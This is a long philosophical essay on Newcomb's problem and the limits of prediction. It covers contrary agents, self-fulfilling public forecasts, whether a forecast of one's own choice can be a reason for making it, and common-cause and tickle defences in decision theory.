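A predictor with better information can correctly predict even a contrary agent. Scriven allows for this if the agent wrongly thinks it knows all the predictor's data, infers a definite forecast from the data it knows about, and acts against that forecast. A predictor that knows about the mistake can foresee the agent's choice. For instance, the agent may think the predictor has seen only its past choices, when the predictor has also read its diary. Newcomb's story usually gives the predictor an advantage of this kind, since the agent doesn't know how the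 forecasts are made.

Schlesinger (1977), in *The Unpredictability of Some Human Choices*, went further and denied that the so-called predictor has great predictive powers. He held that no evidence could ever establish its proficiency. That seems too strong. As Scriven points out, a trial period can show that an instrument is reliable even if nobody understands it. Its readings might even be off by one place, provided that the error is constant. But a trial can't guarantee that the instrument will keep working once a contrary agent has access to its readings.

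### Who runs out of time?

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Jane Shelby Richardson and David Lewis, who later became a leading defender of two-boxing, argued that Scriven's proof takes for granted that the predictor and the agent can both finish their calculations. If the predictor can't finish, its failure shows only that it needed a bigger computer, while an agent that can't finish never works out which prediction it has to defy.

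How much calculation the predictor and the agent each need depends on how much the other does. For example, suppose the predictor can do b steps of calculation and the agent can do a steps, and that reproducing the other's work always takes at least one step more than the other has available. For both to finish, b must be at least a + 1 and a must be at least b + 1. No pair of numbers satisfies both conditions. Lewis and Richardson see no reason to accept the assumption that some pair does, which they call the Compatibility Premise.

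They think the premise is easy to miss because of an ambiguity. For any given agent, some predictor can do enough calculation against it, and the same is true with the roles reversed. This doesn't imply that a predictor and an agent can both do enough against each other, just as every number has a larger one but no two numbers are each larger than the other.

Scriven could reply by giving the agent unlimited time, so that it never has to choose until it has either found the forecast or learned that the predictor can't finish. Lewis and Richardson answer that the predictor may then have unlimited time too. If either the agent or the predictor ever finished, the other could too, and the Compatibility Premise would be true. If the premise is false, both must calculate forever, which Lewis and Richardson say is impossible even in principle.

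They also reject a popular shortcut, in which the predictor works out a forecast and then reverses it because the agent is contrary. This fails because the agent is trying to reproduce the *final* forecast, however many reversals led to it.

This reply works for the ordinary Newcomb problem, where the Predictor can have far more computing power than the agent. It doesn't work if the second box is transparent, because a contrary agent can then learn the forecast just by looking and do the opposite. No forecast would then be true, however much computing power the Predictor has.

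An onlooker can still foresee what will happen. If they know that the Predictor is going to fill the box, they can write "full box, agent takes both" in a private notebook and be right. So Takács, who traces the argument to Karl Popper's papers of 1950, goes too far in concluding that determinism contradicts itself and that an omniscient predictor can't exist even in a Platonic sense. The contrary agent defeats forecasts that reach it, but its behaviour may still follow from the laws of nature and the state of the world, including the forecast. Scriven himself notes that the number of predictors an agent can falsify is at most one less than the number of options it has, so an agent with two options can defy only one of two predictors who disagree.

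### Published forecasts of a crowd

Economists faced a similar difficulty with polls and price forecasts, which people read and react to. In 1954, Herbert Simon wrote about election polls, and Grunberg and Modigliani took up the general problem in *The Predictability of Social Events*. Both papers set out to show that a published forecast can account for people's reactions to it and still come true (Palacio-Vera, 2023, *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*).

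Suppose a forecaster announces that a share p of a large crowd will one-box, and the share who then one-box is R(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p. The more one-boxing people expect, the fewer of them one-box. If the forecaster announces 90%, only 18% one-box, and if the announcement is 20%, 74% do. Only an announcement of 50% comes true, because setting p equal to 0.9 − 0.8p gives 1.8p = 0.9, so p = 0.5.

Such a point must exist whenever R is continuous and stays between 0 and 1. The difference R(p) − p is at least zero at p = 0, because R(0) is at least 0, and at most zero at p = 1, because R(1) is at most 1. Since the difference is continuous, it must equal zero for some p from 0 to 1, and the forecast is correct at that p. The 1954 papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this result to several quantities at once.

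A correct forecast may exist without anyone being able to find it. The forecaster has to know R, and Palacio-Vera points out that this includes knowing how far people will believe the forecast. Suppose that only half the crowd now hears the forecast, and that 70% of those who don't hear it one-box. The actual share becomes half of 0.7 plus half of 0.9 − 0.8p, or 0.8 − 0.4p, so the correct announcement is now about 57% instead of 50%.

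Palacio-Vera's own model has two types of people. "Trackers" do what they expect most others to do, and "hermits" do the opposite. If everyone is a tracker, the forecaster's difficulty is being believed. If they all fully believe the forecaster, a public forecast can be correct even when a correct private one is impossible, because people learn from the announcement what to expect and act on it, as happens in a bank run.

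Scriven objected that voters' reaction to an election forecast may not be continuous, because it may jump at 50%, where the predicted winner changes. Suppose a candidate has 55% support, but 10% of all voters will desert the candidate if the forecast shows a win. Any forecast above 50% then leads to a vote of 45%, and any forecast of 50% or less leads to 55%, so no forecast is correct. If only 3% of all voters would desert, a forecast of 52% comes true. Scriven adds that a single contrary voter who knows how the electorate reacts and is rich enough to repeat the poll could foil a precise forecast.

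Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, continued Grunberg and Modigliani's investigation with a model of trade under uncertainty. Jordan found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

### From a crowd to one agent

A crowd can split, with half its members one-boxing and half two-boxing, but a single agent must do one or the other. Let R(f) be the agent's choice after reading forecast f, where 1 means one-boxing and 0 means two-boxing. A contrary agent, who always does the opposite of the forecast, has R(0) = 1 and R(1) = 0, so neither forecast is a fixed point.

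Letting the Predictor announce a probability p that the agent will one-box doesn't help if the agent still responds deterministically. Suppose the agent one-boxes on hearing any figure up to 50% and two-boxes on hearing anything higher. R(p), the actual probability of one-boxing after the announcement, is then always 0 or 1, so only a forecast of 0 or 1 could be correct. But the agent one-boxes on hearing 0 and two-boxes on hearing 1. On a graph, R jumps from 1 to 0 at the 50% mark, passing from above the line R(p) = p to below it without meeting it.

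Randomising can give R a fixed point. If the agent hears p and one-boxes with probability 1 − p, R is continuous and has a fixed point at 50%. Scriven claimed that a contrary agent can falsify statistical forecasts just as easily as forecasts of single acts. If the predictor says that the agent will pick from some group of options r% of the time, the agent does so (100 − r)% of the time. But when r is 50, this makes the forecast correct. To falsify every forecast, the agent needs a discontinuous rule, such as one-boxing with probability 1 − p except on hearing 50%, when it never one-boxes.

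A Predictor that knows the exact probability of each choice can still mispredict what the agent does. If the agent is 50% likely to one-box, the Predictor still has to fill the box or leave it empty, and it will be wrong about half the time. In general, if the agent one-boxes with probability p and the Predictor independently fills the box with the same probability, the act matches the contents with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is 82% at p = 0.9 and 50% at p = 0.5.

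Randomising isn't a good way to make money from such a Predictor either. Aaronson calculates the average payoff as 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p), where p is the probability that the agent one-boxes, so the payoff rises with p. An agent that tosses a fair coin averages $500,500, and one that is certain to one-box gets $1,000,000. The coin-tosser does far worse under Nozick's rule, which leaves the box empty for anyone who relies on chance. That rule requires the Predictor to foresee only that the agent will toss a coin, not how it will land.

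### An agent stronger than the Predictor

Now suppose the agent has no wish to be contrary and wants only money, but has *more* computing power than the Predictor. *Example decision theory problem*, a post by the LessWrong user cousin_it, calls this case "agent simulates predictor".

1. The Predictor knows the agent's program but has too little time to run it to the end. It looks for a short argument about what the agent will do.
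2. The agent has enough time to run the Predictor's program and see its forecast.
3. Once the agent knows the forecast, it knows what is in the box. Two-boxing brings $1,000 more in either case, so it two-boxes.
4. The Predictor can work out steps 2 and 3 without running the agent's program. It forecasts two-boxing and leaves the box empty.
5. The agent runs the Predictor's program, learns that the box is empty, takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

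A weaker agent that couldn't compute the forecast might have one-boxed and received $1,000,000. The stronger agent knows the forecast, which is correct, but receives only $1,000 because the Predictor could foresee how it would use that knowledge. It would have received the same amount for the same reason if it had looked into a transparent box.

Both sides finish their calculations here, which may seem to conflict with what Lewis and Richardson said. But the Predictor doesn't replay the agent's deliberation step by step. It needs only a short proof about the result, and this can take much less time than the deliberation itself. We can often tell that a chess computer will win a rook-up endgame without calculating its moves. The short proof is available because the agent responds in the same way to either forecast. If the agent were contrary, there would be no true forecast for the Predictor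 to prove. (The endless regress of two programs running each other doesn't arise, because only the agent simulates.)

A predictor weaker than the agent can therefore be perfectly reliable. It can't be reliable against every agent of that strength, since a strong agent could decide to defy the prediction, but an agent that wants only money has no reason to do so in Newcomb's problem.

The story leaves open whether a strong agent must two-box. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, by the user orthonormal, credits the problem to Gary Drescher and describes Vladimir Slepnev's formal model, in which either the agent or the Predictor has more computing power and the other has stronger axioms. The stronger axioms can prove that the weaker system is sound, as the usual axioms of set theory (ZFC) can prove that the usual axioms of arithmetic (PA) are. So in a sense each side can know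 how the other will act. The agent is a program that looks for proofs about what would follow from each of its possible choices. In one case it one-boxes for the right reasons, and in another it two-boxes by much the same reasoning as in the list above. The agent's choice therefore depends on what it can prove about how its choice and the forecast are connected, as well as on its access to the forecast.

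### Choices that depend on noise

Even a Predictor with unlimited computing power might struggle to predict an agent who is almost indifferent between the two choices. If the amount in the transparent box were gradually raised, most one-boxers would at some point switch to taking both boxes, since few would turn down $900,000 in cash because of a forecast. Close to that point, a momentary distraction might determine which choice the agent makes.

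Suppose, for example, that a person's switching point is normally distributed with a mean of $20,000 and a standard deviation of $1,000, and that the variation comes from events after the forecast or from processes no scan could detect. With $20,000 in the transparent box, the chance of one-boxing is 50%, and the Predictor can do no better than guess. With $18,000, the chance is about 98%. With the usual $1,000, the average switching point is 19 standard deviations away, so the noise makes no practical difference.

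So the limit is real, but for people torn between two sums of money it applies only to a narrow band of amounts. If someone finds the arguments for the two acts equally convincing, a stray thought could tip the balance at any amount. Suppose that 10 of our 100 people are in this state and the Predictor is right about everyone else. It will be right about half of the 10 on average, so its overall accuracy will be 95%. Near-indifference therefore rules out a perfect Predictor, but 95% is enough for Newcomb's problem, because EDT favours one-boxing at any accuracy above 50.05%.

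Noise that arises after the forecast can raise the person's payoff. If the person with the $20,000 switching point faces $18,000, the Predictor will sensibly expect one-boxing and fill the box. About one time in fifty, a whim makes the person take both boxes and get $1,018,000. The whim is profitable only because nothing in the person's earlier state indicated it. A plan to have such a whim would be part of that earlier state, and the Predictor could take it into account.

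Quantum physics might make some of this noise unpredictable in principle. When a reader raised this point, Aaronson replied that a Predictor who knew the quantum state of the agent's brain could still calculate the probability of each choice. He acknowledged the possible objection that the Predictor couldn't learn that state without violating the no-cloning theorem, which says that no procedure can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state. Whether this matters depends on how much quantum events in the brain affect human choices, and we can't learn that from the thought experiment.

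### Arguments that nobody has thought of yet

The essay and the rebuttal existed before anyone read them, so the Predictor could include them in its model. But the agent might think of a new argument while standing in front of the boxes. Popper argued that we can't predict today what we will discover only tomorrow, because anyone who predicts the content of a discovery has already made it. If the agent's choice depends on a discovery, it seems the Predictor can't foresee the choice.

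Popper's point is strongest for people predicting themselves. The Encyclopedia.com article *Self Prediction* describes a related regress. An agent who tries to predict its own act from its causes has to count the prediction as one of them, then its knowledge of that further cause, and so on, so it can never finish the calculation. The Predictor avoids this difficulty because it is predicting someone else, who can't see the result. It only has to work out the new argument before the agent does, just as a teacher may already have seen every mistake a new pupil is about to make.

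Constructor Theory's *Newcomb’s Paradox* explains how a predictor could foresee even an idea nobody has ever had. (Constructor theory is an approach to physics that describes which transformations are possible and which are not.) In the paper's version of the problem, a programmed automaton tries to get as many puppies as it can from two boxes. Box B contains one puppy. Box A contains three if the Predictor expects the automaton to open only A, and one if it expects the automaton to open both. The Predictor forecasts the choice by running a perfect simulation of the automaton before filling the boxes, so opening only A gets three puppies and opening both gets two.

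The automaton can be replaced with a person who can create new knowledge. On this account, nobody can know a new idea before someone creates it, but the simulation is as creative as the person, so it can create the idea first. The contents of the boxes then depend on the simulation's choice, which was unpredictable until the simulation made it. The Predictor has therefore arranged for the thinking to happen early rather than foreseen its result.

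This answers the claim that new ideas make a Predictor impossible, but it requires the Predictor to run a simulation detailed enough to come up with new ideas, in surroundings that would prompt the same ones. The Predictor can't save time by skipping steps. Constructor Theory holds that there is no other way to get the relevant knowledge. That may be true of the idea itself, but the Predictor only has to predict the agent's choice. If a philosopher has defended two-boxing for thirty years and is now thinking up a new argument, we can be fairly sure which side it will support without knowing what it says. A full simulation is necessary only for someone whose new idea might change their mind.

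A simulation can't reliably predict the result of a quantum measurement. Suppose the agent decides by measuring the spin of a particle prepared so that both results are equally likely. Even if the simulation is exact, the real agent may get a different result from the simulated one. But if the simulation is exact and the agent's reasoning is deterministic, any argument that occurs to the simulated agent will also occur to the real one and lead to the same choice.

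## Can a forecast of one's own choice be a reason for it?

Someone who has read a persuasive essay about Newcomb's problem may know how its readers usually respond. If most of them one-box, this reader can forecast their own choice before making it. They might then one-box because they are probably going to do so anyway, or they might infer that the opaque box is probably full and take both. Either way, the forecast becomes part of the reasoning that leads to the choice.

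Gaifman argues that a forecast of one's own choice can't be a reason for it. His acyclicity principle applies to statements of the form "I make A true, for reasons R", where A is something the agent can bring about. R may mention A and the other available options, but it may not depend on the agent's *choosing* any of them. If a trustworthy person offers you $100 to open a window, you have a good reason to open it. If the offer is instead $100 for choosing to open it, you can open the window and make it obvious that you meant to, but you can't try to have an intention just for the sake of having it.

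Gaifman makes an exception for signals to other people. You may meet a friend at the airport, though she could easily get home alone, because you want her to know that you chose to come. Your choice is part of this reason, but only as something your friend will believe. One-boxers can't signal to the Predictor in this way, because it formed its belief before they chose.

The principle also has a probabilistic form. Gaifman calls an event "given-world" if the agent judges that its choice has no bearing on the event, as we normally judge about past events. The agent's choices must be probabilistically independent of given-world events, because otherwise the agent could use its beliefs about those events to estimate its own choice.

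You can easily make such an estimate without noticing. Suppose you think that the Predictor is 95% accurate whichever act you choose, and that the opaque box is 60% likely to be full. If x is your probability of one-boxing, then 0.95x + 0.05(1 − x) = 0.6, so x is about 0.61. Your guess about the box is therefore also a forecast of your own choice. If you have no probability for one-boxing, you can't have a definite probability for a full box, though you can say that it lies between 5% and 95%.

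EDT needs neither number, but the conditional probabilities it uses, 95% and 5%, already make the act and the box's contents dependent. Gaifman's rule forbids this dependence if the contents are a given-world event, so his verdict on Newcomb's problem depends on whether they are one.

### Cassandra and Jonah

In Gaifman's main example, Clive asks Eve to lend him $1,000 and promises to repay it in a couple of weeks with $500 interest. Eve is inclined to agree. She then meets Cassandra, who knows them both and has an excellent record of predicting what people do. Cassandra warns her that Clive will probably break his promise, and adds that Eve will lend him the money anyway.

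Eve combines her own probabilities with Cassandra's and gives Cassandra's a weight of 0.8. If she doesn't lend the money, her utility is 0.

| If Eve lends the money | Utility | Eve's probability | Cassandra's probability | Combined, Cassandra's weight 0.8 | Combined, Cassandra's weight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Clive repays with interest** | 13 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| **Clive repays only the loan** | 7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
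| **The money is lost** | −16 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| **Expected value of lending** | | 8.9 | −3.3 | −0.86 | +0.36 |

With Cassandra's weight at 0.8, lending has an expected value of −0.86, so Eve should refuse. But refusing would falsify Cassandra's forecast that she would lend. If Eve therefore cuts the weight to 0.7, the expected value becomes +0.36 and she should lend. Lending would make the forecast true and push the weight above 0.8, so she should refuse again, and neither decision still looks better once she has made it.

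According to Gaifman, Eve can't use an expert's advice to guide her choice and also use that choice to assess the expert. Her decision doesn't change how good an expert Cassandra is, only what Eve will know about it. So Eve leaves the forecast about herself out of her deliberation, keeps the weight at 0.8, and refuses. Cassandra's mistake counts only in later assessments of her.

There is a less drastic way to reach the same decision. Eve heard the forecast and then defied it, and even a very good forecaster can't be right about someone who does that. The miss is therefore poor evidence of how well Cassandra judges Clive. With a weight of w, lending is worth 8.9 − 12.2w, which is negative when w is above about 0.73. If Eve lowers the weight only to 0.75, lending is worth −0.25, so refusing is still the right decision. The paradox arises only if she treats her own defiance as serious evidence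 against Cassandra.

In Gaifman's second version, Eve can't make this adjustment. She trusts anyone who has been right at least 80% of the time over five or more predictions, and otherwise does what she prefers, which is to lend. Cassandra has been right seven times out of eight. If Eve refuses, the record falls to seven out of nine, or 78%, so Cassandra no longer counts as an expert and Eve should lend. If Eve lends, the record rises to eight out of nine and she should refuse. Gaifman's ban solves this case too, though Eve could also replace her rule, which lets a single defied forecast disqualify an expert.

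Jonah is Cassandra's opposite. He gives advice and adds, "I know you'll take my advice." Taking it makes his forecast correct, which makes the advice look better. Suppose that Jonah also advises Eve against lending, but his weight is only 0.7. Lending is then worth +0.36, so she should ignore him. However, either choice can support itself by changing his weight. If she refuses to lend, his forecast comes true, and if that raises his weight to 0.75, lending is worth −0.25 and refusing seems right. If she lends, his forecast fails, and if that lowers his weight to 0.65, lending is worth +0.97 and seems right as well.

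Gaifman's rule breaks the tie by keeping the weight at 0.7, so Eve lends. Jonah's forecast that she will take his advice is an ordinary claim that may turn out true, but it gives her no additional reason to take that advice.

Another of his examples shows that an agent can rightly expect something without having it as a reason. Adam may take one or both of two boxes, each containing $10, and will get a $100 bonus if he acts rationally. He takes both, expects the bonus and gets it. Now suppose opening the second box costs $11. Paying $11 for $10 is irrational, so Adam would lose the bonus if he paid in the hope of earning it. The bonus can't be a reason for his choice, because he gets it only if the choice is rational without it.

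Some forecasts of our own choices do seem usable. If a friend who knows your preferences and calculates faster than you says, "I know you'll choose A", you may take her word for it and choose A. Gaifman replies that you had already chosen whichever option the calculation favoured, and are using your friend as a calculator. Similarly, he says that people who estimate how likely they are to accept a job have left the decision to a sort of inner partner who acts on feeling, and are predicting what this partner will do. These replies preserve the principle, but if we can redescribe any awkward case as one in which the real choice happened earlier, it becomes hard to say what would count against the principle. Gaifman admits that the line between deliberation and intuition is often blurred, and says that a theorist may have to draw it arbitrarily.

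### Twins, coins and boxes

The principle also rules out a well-known argument for cooperating in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each player gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 11 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. If the players are identical twins, each may think, "We reason alike, so if I choose to cooperate, my twin will too, and 10 is better than 1." Gaifman objects that this reason refers to the player's own choosing. Continuing the reasoning also undermines it, because a player whose twin follows the argument and cooperates does better by defecting.

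He has no objection to a version that leaves the reasoning out. If there were evidence that the two *acts* tend to match, whatever the explanation, it could be rational to cooperate. With these payoffs, EDT recommends cooperation if the probability that the twin matches my act, averaged over my two options, is above 0.55. David Lewis thought similarity between the players could easily provide the needed correlation. Gaifman answers that similarity doesn't imply dependence. If we toss two identical coins in separate rooms, one result is no evidence about the other.

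That is true if we know how the coins are biased. But suppose they come from the same batch, and either both land heads 90% of the time or both land tails 90% of the time, with equal probability. If the first coin lands heads, the probability that the second does too is 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, because the first toss is evidence about the batch. Similarly, if twins don't yet know where their shared way of reasoning leads, what one of them does is evidence of where it leads. Gaifman can still object that I may not treat my own choice as evidence while I am making it. His case against the twins then depends on the acyclicity principle, and the coin example gives it no independent support.

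Gaifman recommends one-boxing, even though the prediction is in the past. He thinks the story of a being that foresees the choice is needlessly circular, because it offers a prediction of the choice as a reason for the choice. He replaces it with a long series of trials in which Eve takes part and also watches others. People who take only the opaque box nearly always find it full, and people who take both boxes nearly always find it empty. Given this evidence, he doesn't think Eve can still say that her choice has no bearing on what she will find. The contents are then not a given-world event even though they are already settled, and she may use the correlation. He compares someone who refuses to learn from it to a gambler who sees a coin land tails 90 times out of 100 and still bets on heads at even odds because the coin looks symmetrical.

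The comparison assumes that a correlation without any causal influence gives the choice a "bearing" on the box, which two-boxers deny. A two-boxer may agree with every frequency Eve has observed, whereas the gambler is wrong about how likely heads is. Gaifman says that the agent must decide which events its choices have no bearing on before applying the principle. The principle therefore doesn't settle Newcomb's problem, since a follower of CDT could accept it, classify the box's contents as given-world, and take both boxes.

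### Betting on what you will do

Gaifman's principle implies that an agent has no usable probabilities for the options it is deliberating about, a thesis Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi had already defended. Their arguments rely on a standard way of measuring degrees of belief. If you think $7 is a fair price for a bet that pays $10 if it rains, your probability of rain is 0.7.

Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, reconstructs Spohn's argument roughly as follows. Suppose you would rather walk to work than cycle, but would cycle for anything over $4. If someone offers you a bet that costs $10 and pays $15 if you cycle, you will take it and cycle, because you gain $5. If the bet costs $4 and pays $6, you will refuse it, because you would gain only $2. The ratio of price to prize is two-thirds in both cases. Your willingness to bet depends on the gain and not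 on the ratio, so no ratio can measure how likely you think you are to cycle.

Levi treats the bet and the act as one decision. Suppose you prefer one-boxing, and a bet pays $10 if you one-box. You can place the bet and then win it by one-boxing, so you should be willing to pay any price up to $10. If betting prices measure your probabilities, you are then certain to one-box. But Levi also holds that an option isn't open to you if you are certain you won't take it. Only the rational options would then be open, so rules of rational choice could never exclude an open option. To avoid this result, he denies that agents have probabilities for their options while deliberating.

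Rabinowicz objects that willingness to do two things together doesn't imply willingness to do one of them. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may want to swerve into the next lane and accelerate, but won't want to accelerate if there is any doubt about the swerve. Likewise, someone who might not one-box shouldn't pay $10 for a bet that pays at most $10. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, replies that there can be no such doubt when the agent has the option of betting and one-boxing together, because an option is something the agent can carry out if it chooses. If the agent has to consider the bet separately and wonder whether it will one-box, it has stopped deliberating about one-boxing.

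Levi may well be right about what the offer does to the agent, but this suggests that the bet is a bad way to measure the agent's probability, because it gives the agent a new motive and so changes that probability. Rabinowicz concludes that in these cases we should keep the probabilities and give up their strict link to bets. He also describes an arrangement that wouldn't disturb the choice. The agent agrees to a price for a bet on its own act without knowing whether it will have to buy the bet or sell it. If it thinks it is 70% likely to one-box, a bet that pays $10 if it does is worth $7, so a price of $7 brings no expected loss either way. At $6, selling the bet would mean an expected loss of $1. An agent that guards against the worst case will therefore accept only $7. Since it doesn't know whether it will buy or sell, it gains no motive to one-box or two-box. Rabinowicz admits that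 such complete uncertainty is very rare.

In his reply, Levi allows that agents can coherently assign such probabilities, but he calls them a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation, since the agent is not permitted to use them to calculate expected values. Spohn similarly argues that we choose the act we like best, however probable it is. Rabinowicz still finds two uses for the probabilities. We can save time by not thinking hard about an unattractive option that we are very unlikely to choose, and changes in the probabilities help to explain why we keep reversing some decisions. Neither use makes "I will probably one-box" a reason to one-box.

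### Making up one's mind

In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek thinks it odd to forbid probabilities for one's own choices during deliberation. When we deliberate, we are uncertain what we will do, and probability is our best theory of uncertainty. In a restaurant, you can judge that you are more likely to order red wine than red wine followed by port, and far more likely to order either than a shot of petrol. If you had a probability for ordering red wine this afternoon, it would be strange for that probability to vanish when the waiter arrives and return once you have ordered.

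An agent who could assign no probability to his own choice would also have none for events he believes are perfectly correlated with it. If Hájek believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes on holiday to Iraq, he could assign no probability to her worrying until he has chosen between Iraq and Italy. If he has a twin who will choose as he does, he could assign none to the twin's choice either. In Newcomb's problem, as the calculation with 95% and 60% showed, the agent would also have no probability for the contents of the box.

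Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that gaps of this kind are common and harmless. Before lunch, Miss Marple is 75% confident that the butler did it. She then finds new evidence and spends the afternoon thinking it over. It would be misleading to say she is still 75% confident, but she hasn't reached a new figure yet. An agent making a decision is likewise partway through an update about what it will do.

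Liu and Price's main argument is about agency and doesn't involve bets. It draws on the philosopher Richard Moran's observation that we normally answer the question "Do I believe that it will rain?" by thinking about the weather, not by studying ourselves. Liu and Price apply this to decisions. A landlady asks whether you will have toast this morning and whether you expect to order toast tomorrow. You answer the first question by deciding and the second by predicting. One day she asks whether you will have toast and whether you expect to order toast *today*. While you are still making up your mind, you can answer the second question only by deciding whether to have toast. An assistant on your phone might predict your order from past breakfasts, but you are the one who takes responsibility for the order.

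Hájek suspects that appeals to agency prove too much. Other people can regard you as free and still estimate what you will do, so freedom alone can't exclude probabilities. That is a fair reply to vague talk about free will, but Moran's point concerns only the person who has to decide, and it allows that person to have a forecast. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) describes a student who lets neuroscientists implant a chip that controls thoughts and behaviour. The neuroscientists say they plan to send the student for a walk at lunchtime, and the student believes them and predicts a walk. This prediction comes from evidence about what will happen, whereas a decision to walk would come from reasons for walking, so an agent can have the evidence without having made the decision.

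The two sides are close on the narrower question of whether a forecast can be a *reason*. James Joyce thinks that agents can have beliefs about their current acts, but he calls reasoning from "I am likely to A" to "I should A" "always fallacious", in a remark quoted by Liu and Price. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2007), Joyce adds that deliberating agents can create evidence about their acts that outweighs the evidence from earlier correlations. If people like you two-box 90% of the time, and you firmly decide to one-box, you now have better evidence about yourself than that statistic. Vavova, writing about Hájek, states the disputed view as a claim about what it is rational to *take into account*. In that form, the view doesn't require anyone to forget a forecast.

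A forecast of one choice can, however, be a reason for another. If you know that you drink too much at parties, you have a reason to stay at home tonight. Levi explicitly allows agents to assign probabilities to what they will do later.

None of this refutes EDT, which relies on conditional claims such as "If I one-box, the box is probably full." Someone can accept that claim without forecasting their own act, whereas someone who reasons "I will probably one-box, so I should" uses a forecast of the act as support for it. Rabinowicz notes that the Levi–Spohn thesis concerns only unconditional probabilities. An agent may have an opinion about what each act would indicate without having one about what it will do.

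### An argument that the Predictor foresaw

Now suppose that the Predictor foresaw how the essay would affect each of its 100 readers. A two-boxer can explain why the persuaded readers get rich without crediting their choices. On this account, the essay caused the Predictor to fill their boxes and later caused them to one-box. The full box and the choice are effects of a common cause, and the choice does not cause the box to be full.

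This is right as an account of the causes. But the essay is only part of the common cause, since all 100 people read it and not all of them one-box. Ninety of the boxes are full and ten are empty. Someone who knows only that they have read the essay should think their box is 90% likely to be full. That probability rises to 100% if they one-box and falls to zero if they two-box. The 90 differ from the ten in how they respond to the essay, and each person's choice reveals their response. So an agent can know that the essay influenced both the prediction and the choice, and still learn something about the box from their own choice.

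A persuaded reader who takes both boxes because they conclude that the opaque box must be full is in the same position as Eve with Cassandra. They infer that the box is full from a forecast that they will one-box, and then make the forecast false by taking both. A careful two-boxer relies on dominance instead.

Gaifman would also object to how the common cause is used in the reasoning. An onlooker can say that the essay caused the reader to one-box. Readers who are still deliberating can't count this among their reasons, because causing a choice doesn't make something a reason for it. They can only ask whether the essay's claims are true. For all they know, a hypnotist has already fixed their choice, but they can't deliberate on that assumption. This limits what two-boxers can say to themselves while deciding, but they can still point out that nothing they do will change what is in the boxes.

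Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, accept the common cause and draw the opposite conclusion from it. A rational person's beliefs, desires and decisions cohere over time, so the same psychology that a predictor detects in an interview also produces the later choice. They compare choosing one box to a golfer's follow-through, which can't affect the ball because the ball is already in the air. But a golfer who plans to stop the swing at impact will hit bad shots, because the swing is a single movement. They therefore deny that someone who one-boxed and won the million would have received $1,001,000 by taking both boxes.

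The golf analogy is a good argument for being the sort of person who will one-box. A golfer who plans to stop early swings differently before impact. But if somebody grabs the club just after impact, the ball flies on as before. Two-boxers can say that the decision in front of the boxes is like the grab, since it comes after everything that could have affected the money. Viger and colleagues would answer that a rational agent's decision can't come from nowhere, as the grab does. That answer explains why the Predictor is so often right, but it doesn't show that a different decision would have been accompanied by different contents in the boxes, which their argument needs.

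Even some two-boxers think that causal independence isn't enough to justify their choice. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells favour two-boxing but reject the principle that it is always irrational to choose an option when another is better in every state the agent can't influence. Their counterexample builds on a case in which an agent may take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor called the Frustrater has put $100 into whichever box it expected the agent not to take, or $50 into each if it expected the agent to take the envelope. Whatever probabilities the agent gives the three predictions, the expected contents of A and B add up to $100. At least one box therefore has a causal expected value of $50 or more, so causal decision theory (CDT) rejects the envelope. But whichever box the agent takes will almost certainly be empty, and Spencer and Wells say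 the agent should take the envelope.

The agent also needs a forecast of its own choice to work out which box CDT recommends, because whichever of A and B it expects to take, the other looks better. In the standard Newcomb problem, CDT recommends taking both boxes whatever the agent expects to do.

### Do known reasons leave anything to learn?

Spencer and Wells mention Ellery Eells, who argued in 1982 that EDT recommends two-boxing after all. His defence, which philosophers often call the "tickle defence", starts from cases such as the gene that causes both lung cancer and a desire to smoke. The gene makes people smoke only by giving them a craving. A person who feels the craving already has evidence of having the gene, and smoking adds no further evidence.

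Suppose half of a population of 1,000 people carry the gene. Suppose also that 90% of the carriers and 10% of the others feel the craving, and that 80% of people with the craving smoke, compared with 20% of people without it.

| | Smokers | Smokers with the gene | Non-smokers | Non-smokers with the gene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **500 who feel the craving** | 400 | 360 (90%) | 100 | 90 (90%) |
| **500 who don't** | 100 | 10 (10%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
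| **All 1,000** | 500 | 370 (74%) | 500 | 130 (26%) |

Smoking is strong evidence of the gene in the whole population, but it is no evidence for someone who knows whether they feel the craving. EDT then permits that person to smoke if they enjoy it, as CDT does.

Eells generalised this from cravings to reasons. If a common cause can affect the act only through the agent's beliefs and desires, and the agent knows what these are, the act provides no further evidence about the common cause. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who knows its own reasons should therefore consider the opaque box equally likely to be full whichever act it performs. Two-boxing then has an expected payoff $1,000 higher under EDT too.

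To test this against a Predictor that models reasons, suppose that a new group of 100 agents all know that they have exactly the same reasons, and that 90 of them one-box and ten two-box. The Predictor sees only the reasons, so it can't tell the agents apart and fills all 100 opaque boxes. Eells's defence works here, since two-boxers are no more likely than one-boxers to find the opaque box empty. The Predictor is also right about 90% of the agents. But it is wrong about every two-boxer, whereas in Newcomb's story two-boxers nearly always find the opaque box empty.

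Suppose that 50 of the 100 agents one-box and 50 two-box, and that the Predictor is right about 95% of each group. It must be responding to something other than the shared reasons, such as how much weight each agent will give them. An agent has a 95% chance of a full box if it one-boxes and a 5% chance if it two-boxes, even though it already knew its reasons. EDT therefore again recommends one-boxing.

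Eells's supporters could give the agent this further information too. If the agent knows everything the Predictor used, and has worked out what follows from it, it knows the prediction. Its choice then gives it no new evidence about what is in the box, and EDT recommends two-boxing. But the defence gets this result by revealing the prediction, and EDT already recommends two-boxing when the second box is transparent.

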